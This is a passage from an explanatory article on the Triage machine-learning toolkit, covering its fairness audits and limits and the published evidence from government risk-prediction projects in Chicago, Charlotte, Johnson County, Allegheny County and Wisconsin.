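These importances are much less useful to a landlord who wants to know why his building is on the list. For each prediction, according to DSSG, Triage copies the five features that matter most to the model overall, so every landlord would get the same five reasons. Ghani asked Congress for explanations that let people contest a decision, and an agency would need another tool to provide them.

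The analysts can also evaluate a model on a subset of the cohort, such as homes on the south side. The model still trains on and scores homes across the whole city. Triage applies the cutoff again within the subset, so precision at the top 100 for the south side covers the 100 highest-scored southern homes. In the earlier example, only 20 southern homes were on the city's list, so inspectors would not visit most of these 100. The subset result measures how well the model ranks southern homes against each other. The city needs the bias audit to see how the actual list affects the south side.

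### What the bias audit computes, and who uses it

A bias audit compares a model's error rates or selection rates across groups such as race, sex or age. Triage runs the audit with Aequitas if analysts add a section to the configuration file that names the attributes to compare, where to find them, and the cutoffs to use. Analysts set these cutoffs separately from those for other metrics because the audits take a lot of computing. Triage audits every model it builds, on training and test data and on each subset.

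Aequitas compares each group with a reference group, by default the largest. A sample report from DSSG covers six fairness measures. Two compare how often the model selects members of each group, and four compare the groups on different kinds of error.

In the earlier example, precision was the same on both sides of the city, so the ratio for fruitless visits is 1. But the list missed 47 percent of the violations in the north and 80 percent in the south, a ratio of 1.7. A real city would struggle to calculate the second ratio because it can't count the violations it missed.

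Aequitas reports both ratios, and the people running the project have to decide which one matters. *Aequitas* (2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, says there is no consensus on which trade-offs to make across policy problems, and presents the tool as a way to inform decisions. The analysts also choose the reference group, which can change the ratios.

Audition does not use the audit results when it chooses a model. DSSG's code shows that Triage saves those results in their own database tables, while Audition works from a table of evaluation scores such as precision and recall. None of Triage's built-in metrics compares groups. A team can write its own metric, but DSSG's evaluation code passes it only the scores, selections, labels and settings. Because the metric doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, it can't measure a disparity between groups.

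Someone therefore has to bring fairness into the decision by hand. DSSG lists bias analysis among the postmodeling tools, which analysts use after Audition has filtered the models. By then the filters may have dropped the fairest one. Suppose C found the same share of violations on both sides of the city. The filters would still have dropped it for missing the minimum by 0.01 in one year, and a team that looked only at the remaining models would never know. The audits of the rejected models are still in the database, though, so a team can compare fairness before it filters. I doubt many busy teams do so unprompted.

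According to DSSG, Aequitas 1.0.0 and later can also correct a model's selections by setting a different cutoff for each group. Triage's evaluation code uses only the auditing parts of Aequitas, so a city that wanted this correction would have to add it as a separate step.

### What Triage can't do, and whether it is still maintained

Triage requires the agency's data to be in PostgreSQL, a free database system, and the agency needs someone who can write queries for it. An agency that keeps its inspection records in spreadsheets has to move them into the database first. The algorithms don't have to come from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, but they must follow its conventions and predict a yes-or-no outcome. Triage can rank homes by the chance of a serious violation, but it can't predict how many violations a home will have.

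It also doesn't estimate whether an intervention works, so the city still needs a field trial to find out whether its inspections make homes safer.

Triage ranks entities by a score and checks the ranking against recorded outcomes. Its developers did not build it to evaluate language models. A chatbot that answers a tenant's question about mold produces no ranking to check, and usually no outcome is recorded, so a city that buys a chatbot needs a different kind of test.

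Triage was still available in 2026. In July, DSSG's *Triage* repository on GitHub listed Carnegie Mellon as the maintainer and held 2,196 recorded changes to the code. By November, the current release was 6.0.0, according to DSSG's *Triage* page on the Python Package Index. The page gives no release date, but the release was uploaded using a version of Python from August 2025, so it can't be older than that. The documentation has not kept up as well. The installation instructions require PostgreSQL 13 or later but give a command that installs PostgreSQL 12.

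## What happened when agencies used these methods?

Agencies and Ghani's teams have published results from several projects, including four that illustrate the extent of the evidence. All four tested a risk model on past data, but only the project in Johnson County, Kansas, measured an effect on people.

| Project | Live use | Measured effect on people | Does the paper mention Triage? |
|---|---|---|---|
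| Childhood lead poisoning, Chicago | Small pilot | None | No |
| Police early intervention, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Planned in 2016 | None | No |
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | Field trial | Randomized trial | Yes, for all the modeling |
| Rental assistance, Allegheny County | Live predictions that nobody acted on | None; a trial was planned in 2024 | No |

Ghani co-wrote all four papers, and agency staff co-wrote three of them, so none is an independent evaluation. None of them describes a project that an agency abandoned. Teams have less reason to write about abandoned projects, so the published results probably look better than the full record would.

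### Lead poisoning in Chicago

Chicago's health department usually inspects a home after a child has tested high for lead. That is too late for the child, because no known treatment reverses the effects. The department wanted to reach infants before they are harmed, so the project's goal changed from finding hazardous homes to finding children at risk.

In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* (2020), Potash, Ghani and colleagues trained a model on data from 194,786 children born from 2007 to 2012. They tested it on 6,812 children born in 2013 whose families took part in WIC, a nutrition program for low-income households. For comparison, they adapted a simpler regression model from North Carolina, which used housing age, local income, race and neighborhood.

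In this test on past data, 4.9 percent of the children with a later blood test had elevated lead. The model's advantage depended on how many children the city could reach:

| Share of children selected | Precision, machine learning | Precision, regression | Recall, machine learning | Recall, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
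| Top 20% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% | 38.4% |

Machine learning doubled the hit rate for a program that could reach one child in 20, but for a program that could reach one in five, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The live deployment ran from October 2016 to September 2017. The department wrote to 478 households with high-risk infants, then phoned to offer an inspection, but completed only 27 inspections. Inspectors found lead paint hazards in 20 of those homes, or 74 percent, compared with an estimated 57 percent of homes in the study population. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

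The low uptake is a bigger problem than the model's accuracy, because a better ranking wouldn't persuade more parents to let an inspector in. Fewer than 6 percent of the offers led to an inspection, compared with 58 percent when a child had already tested high.

Nobody measured whether the pilot lowered children's lead levels. Potash and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Cincinnati in which extensive work on homes did not significantly reduce lead levels overall, but did among Black children, who were at higher risk. Good targeting may therefore matter, but the city running the pilot would need its own trial to find out.

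### Police officers in Charlotte-Mecklenburg

The Charlotte-Mecklenburg police already had a system that flagged officers who crossed set thresholds, such as three uses of force in 90 days. A supervisor then decided whether the officer needed help such as counseling or training. Carton, Helsby and colleagues built a model with 432 features to predict which officers would have an adverse event in the next year, such as an unjustified use of force, a sustained complaint or a preventable accident (*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, 2016).

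This was a test on past data:

| | Existing thresholds | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Officers with an adverse event whom the system missed | 40 | 35 |
| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from 197 fewer false alarms. The model found just five more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event, and nine in ten of the officers it flagged did not have one. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to training, but the flags would be a poor basis for discipline.

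The labels came from the department's internal investigations. If investigators wrongly cleared an officer, or nobody reported an incident, the model was trained as if nothing had happened.

A later paper, *Early Intervention Systems* (2018), reports preliminary figures of 20 percent fewer false positives and 75 percent more true positives. The earlier test showed 32 percent fewer false positives and 12 percent more true positives. These results differ so much that another department shouldn't expect to match either set.

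In 2016 the team was installing the model on the department's computers and discussing a pilot of interventions. The department later adopted a system that tracks more than 1,100 factors, according to Govlaunch's *Charlotte, NC implemented an early intervention system to identify problematic police officers*. The listing doesn't specify whose model the system uses or whether officers' conduct improved.

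### Mental health outreach in Johnson County

Johnson County wanted to reach people with mental health needs before they returned to jail. Its mental health center's mobile crisis team could contact 100 extra people a month. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) used Triage to build a model that predicts who will have a new jail booking within a year.

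The researchers chose a model group by its average precision at the top 100 and by how often it was among the best. In the final test on past data, 82 of the 100 highest-scored people returned to jail. This was 12 percent better than ranking people by their bookings in the previous year, which implies that the simple ranking would have found a little over 70. A county without data scientists could produce that ranking in a spreadsheet.

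The field trial then tested whether outreach helped, and whom it helped most. The team didn't assume that outreach should start with the people at highest risk, because their needs might be too great for a phone call to make any difference.

The researchers randomly assigned each eligible person to a trial group or a control group. Each month they gave the crisis team 40 names from near the top of the trial group's risk scores, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. The crisis team didn't know who was in which tier. People in the control group could still get help through the county's existing programs.

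In the highest tier, 51 percent of the control group had a new booking within a year, so the model identified people at high risk. That rate was well below the 82 percent in the earlier test, but the trial covered only county residents with a history of mental health needs, and the pandemic later cut jail bookings by about 40 percent.

The measured effects on people in the highest tier were:

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
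|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of its programs | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Only the increase in service use has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The count excludes outreach contacts, so the team's own calls did not add to the increase directly.

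The result for jail bookings, the outcome the county most wanted to change, is inconclusive. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. The paper's abstract credits outreach with effects on ambulance calls and criminal justice involvement, a stronger claim than these numbers support.

Effects on jail and arrests in the lower tiers were small and inconsistent, which is weak evidence for starting with the people at highest risk. Rodolfa and colleagues report a total sample of 3,221 people in the text, but the groups in their table add up to 1,523, of whom 508 were in the highest tier.

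The pandemic made the trial harder to interpret because it overlapped with part of everyone's follow-up year, and the crisis team replaced its second contact, a knock on the door, with a letter. The paper is dated September 2025, but people entered the trial between May 2019 and January 2020, so the results can't show how the program would perform now.

### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

Tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to apply for rental assistance and wait their turn. In a typical group of tenants, about 75 become homeless within a year, and 50 of them never applied. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to choose 100 tenants a month from everyone facing eviction, whether or not they had applied.

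In tests on past data, an average of 20 of the model's top 100 tenants used homelessness services within a year. The figure was 15 when tenants were ranked by how recently they had been homeless, and 3 with an approximation of the waiting list. Most of the improvement over the waiting list therefore came from prioritizing tenants by risk, which the county could do without machine learning.

Early in the project, the team noticed that one of the strongest predictors was whether a tenant's age was missing and had been filled in with an estimate. The county overwrote its demographic records whenever someone used a service, so tenants who later became homeless were more likely to have a recorded age. The predictor therefore leaked information from the future into the model.

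The team then ran the model live without letting it affect anyone's assistance. Of the 100 tenants it selected in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services over the next year. The existing process had missed 17 of those 22. This is evidence that the model works on new data, although it comes from only one list.

Among people who later became homeless, the model identified 55 percent of those who had been homeless before, but just 4 percent of those who had not. In one group of tenants, more than 80 percent of those who received assistance under the existing process had no history of homelessness. If the county switched to the model, it would move much of the money from people at risk of becoming homeless for the first time to people who had been homeless before. That may be the right choice, but precision at the top 100 doesn't show this shift.

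By 2024 the team was planning a randomized trial, but randomly refusing money to eligible tenants is hard to justify. One alternative is to compare people who happen to call when funds are available with people who call when funds have run out. An earlier Chicago study did this and found that callers were 76 percent less likely to become homeless within six months if funds were available. But the Allegheny model would often choose people who never call, and they may respond differently to the money.

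### Does fairness cost accuracy?

An agency that finds a disparity may hesitate to correct it if the correction would make the model less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured this cost on past data in four settings, using Triage for all of them:

| Setting | Selected | Disparity measured between |
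|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San José | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students who are old for their grade and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 funding requests | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The San José project is a real counterpart to the invented city. On past data, the project's model was 30 percent more precise than San José's existing system of risk tiers, and a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed that its predictions were accurate. The study doesn't report whether the inspections made homes safer.

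In each setting, the researchers compared recall between groups, because the programs offer help but can't reach everyone. Before any correction, recall in Johnson County was 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250 percent. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff to equalize recall without changing the length of the total list. They set the cutoffs using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

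The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

The invented city shows how this is possible. Its list has 80 northern homes, 48 of them with violations, and 20 southern homes, 12 of them with violations, so recall is 53 percent in the north and 20 percent in the south. If the city replaced the 20 lowest-ranked northern homes, 12 of which have violations, with the next 20 southern homes, 12 of which also have violations, recall would be 40 percent in both areas and precision would stay at 60 percent. If only six of the added southern homes had violations, precision would fall to 54 percent and recall would still be unequal.

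The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how risky the homes near each cutoff are. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suspect it will be greater when an agency can act on a larger share of cases, or when a model predicts much worse for one group than for others.

In one Johnson County test, every uncorrected model had a significant disparity, so choosing the fairest one would still have left one. It made no practical difference whether the cutoffs were corrected before or after choosing a model. The possibility that Audition might discard the fairest model is therefore less of a concern, as long as the team corrects the one it keeps.

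The study doesn't cover punitive decisions, other definitions of fairness, combinations of traits such as race and sex, or effects on people's later lives. It also doesn't address whether the law would allow different cutoffs by race. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the jail bookings used as labels will be biased, and equalizing recall on those labels won't remove the bias.

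Later projects suggest some limits. In Johnson County, the model ranked Black people less accurately than others in the middle and lower parts of the list, so a correction might involve a larger trade-off if outreach moved to those parts. In Allegheny County, the two best types of model had higher recall for Black tenants than for white tenants, which the team wanted because Black residents face a higher risk of homelessness. But both had lower recall for women than for men. These projects also come from Ghani's circle, so tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

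### Can a prediction justify a decision about someone?

Some critics object to the whole approach. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technologically and that cancel out the promised benefits. They conclude that agencies should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws.

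Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other materials to test their argument. One of their examples is COMPAS, which courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The flaws they discuss include the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it, labels that don't match what an agency cares about, and the difficulty of contesting a decision.

A field trial can test whether acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Johnson County's trial showed that outreach led more people to use mental health services, but it didn't establish that fewer returned to jail. Chicago and Charlotte have good evidence about their predictions but almost none about their interventions, so it remains unclear whether acting on those predictions changed outcomes.

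Careful scoping can improve the label, as it did when the Chicago team switched from hazards to children, but it can't supply data that nobody collects. Allegheny's model predicts who will use homelessness services, so it misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. Vajiac and colleagues argue that most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter. That's plausible, but a trial using the same records would miss the same people.

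Neither scoping nor a trial gives people a way to contest a decision, and a tenant whom the model does not select may never learn that there was a list.

How serious the objection is also depends on what the agency does with a prediction. A wrong prediction by COMPAS can affect whether someone goes free. In Johnson County, a wrong prediction usually means offering help to someone who didn't need it, although someone else could have used that help. This makes Ghani's projects easier to defend than COMPAS. The objection applies only partly to San José's inspections, because the model there scores buildings rather than people.

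### When an accurate model adds little

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which Ghani's teams did not build, gave schools a risk score for each middle school student. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data.

The scores ranked students well. About 97 percent of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent in the high-risk category. To estimate whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical except for their category. They estimated that a high-risk warning raised the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the warnings may have had no effect.

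Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. The state didn't prescribe how schools should act on a score, and it didn't systematically record what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The scoping guide's step on actions would probably have revealed this problem. A large enough randomized trial could have given a clearer answer about whether the scores helped. Two earlier trials of other school warning systems, with 73 and 41 schools, found little benefit beyond a small reduction in chronic absence.

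The state may not have needed individual scores, which is a more serious challenge to Ghani's approach. Perdomo and colleagues built one model with all the data and another with only data on students' schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of students the full model ranked at highest risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the same-sized group ranked highest by the school-level model.

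The full model is clearly better on Ghani's usual measure, precision, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent for the other model. But if tutoring raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, tutoring 1,000 students produces 50 more graduates whichever model is used to select them.

This conclusion depends on how the help works. If tutoring instead prevented one dropout in eight, it would prevent about 49 dropouts among students on the full model's list and 40 among those on the other, and the individual scores would be worth having. To learn which assumption is closer to the truth, an agency needs a trial that compares effects at different levels of risk, as Johnson County's did.

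School-level targeting overlooks struggling students in good schools. It still works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated, but Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City.

A team using Triage could add a school-level ranking as a baseline, but the team would have to think of doing so. The scoping guide's advice to start with actions the agency already takes may make that idea less likely to come up. If a district only offers tutoring, the team will look for students to tutor and may never consider smaller classes or more staff for the five schools that account for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts.

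Chicago's lead project did make a comparison of this kind, because its regression model ranked children largely by neighborhood and housing. The machine learning model was twice as precise as the regression for the 5 percent of children ranked at highest risk. Its most important predictors were past lead levels in the child's census tract, a small area of the city. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from better information about places, and the city could also use that information to decide where to repair whole blocks.
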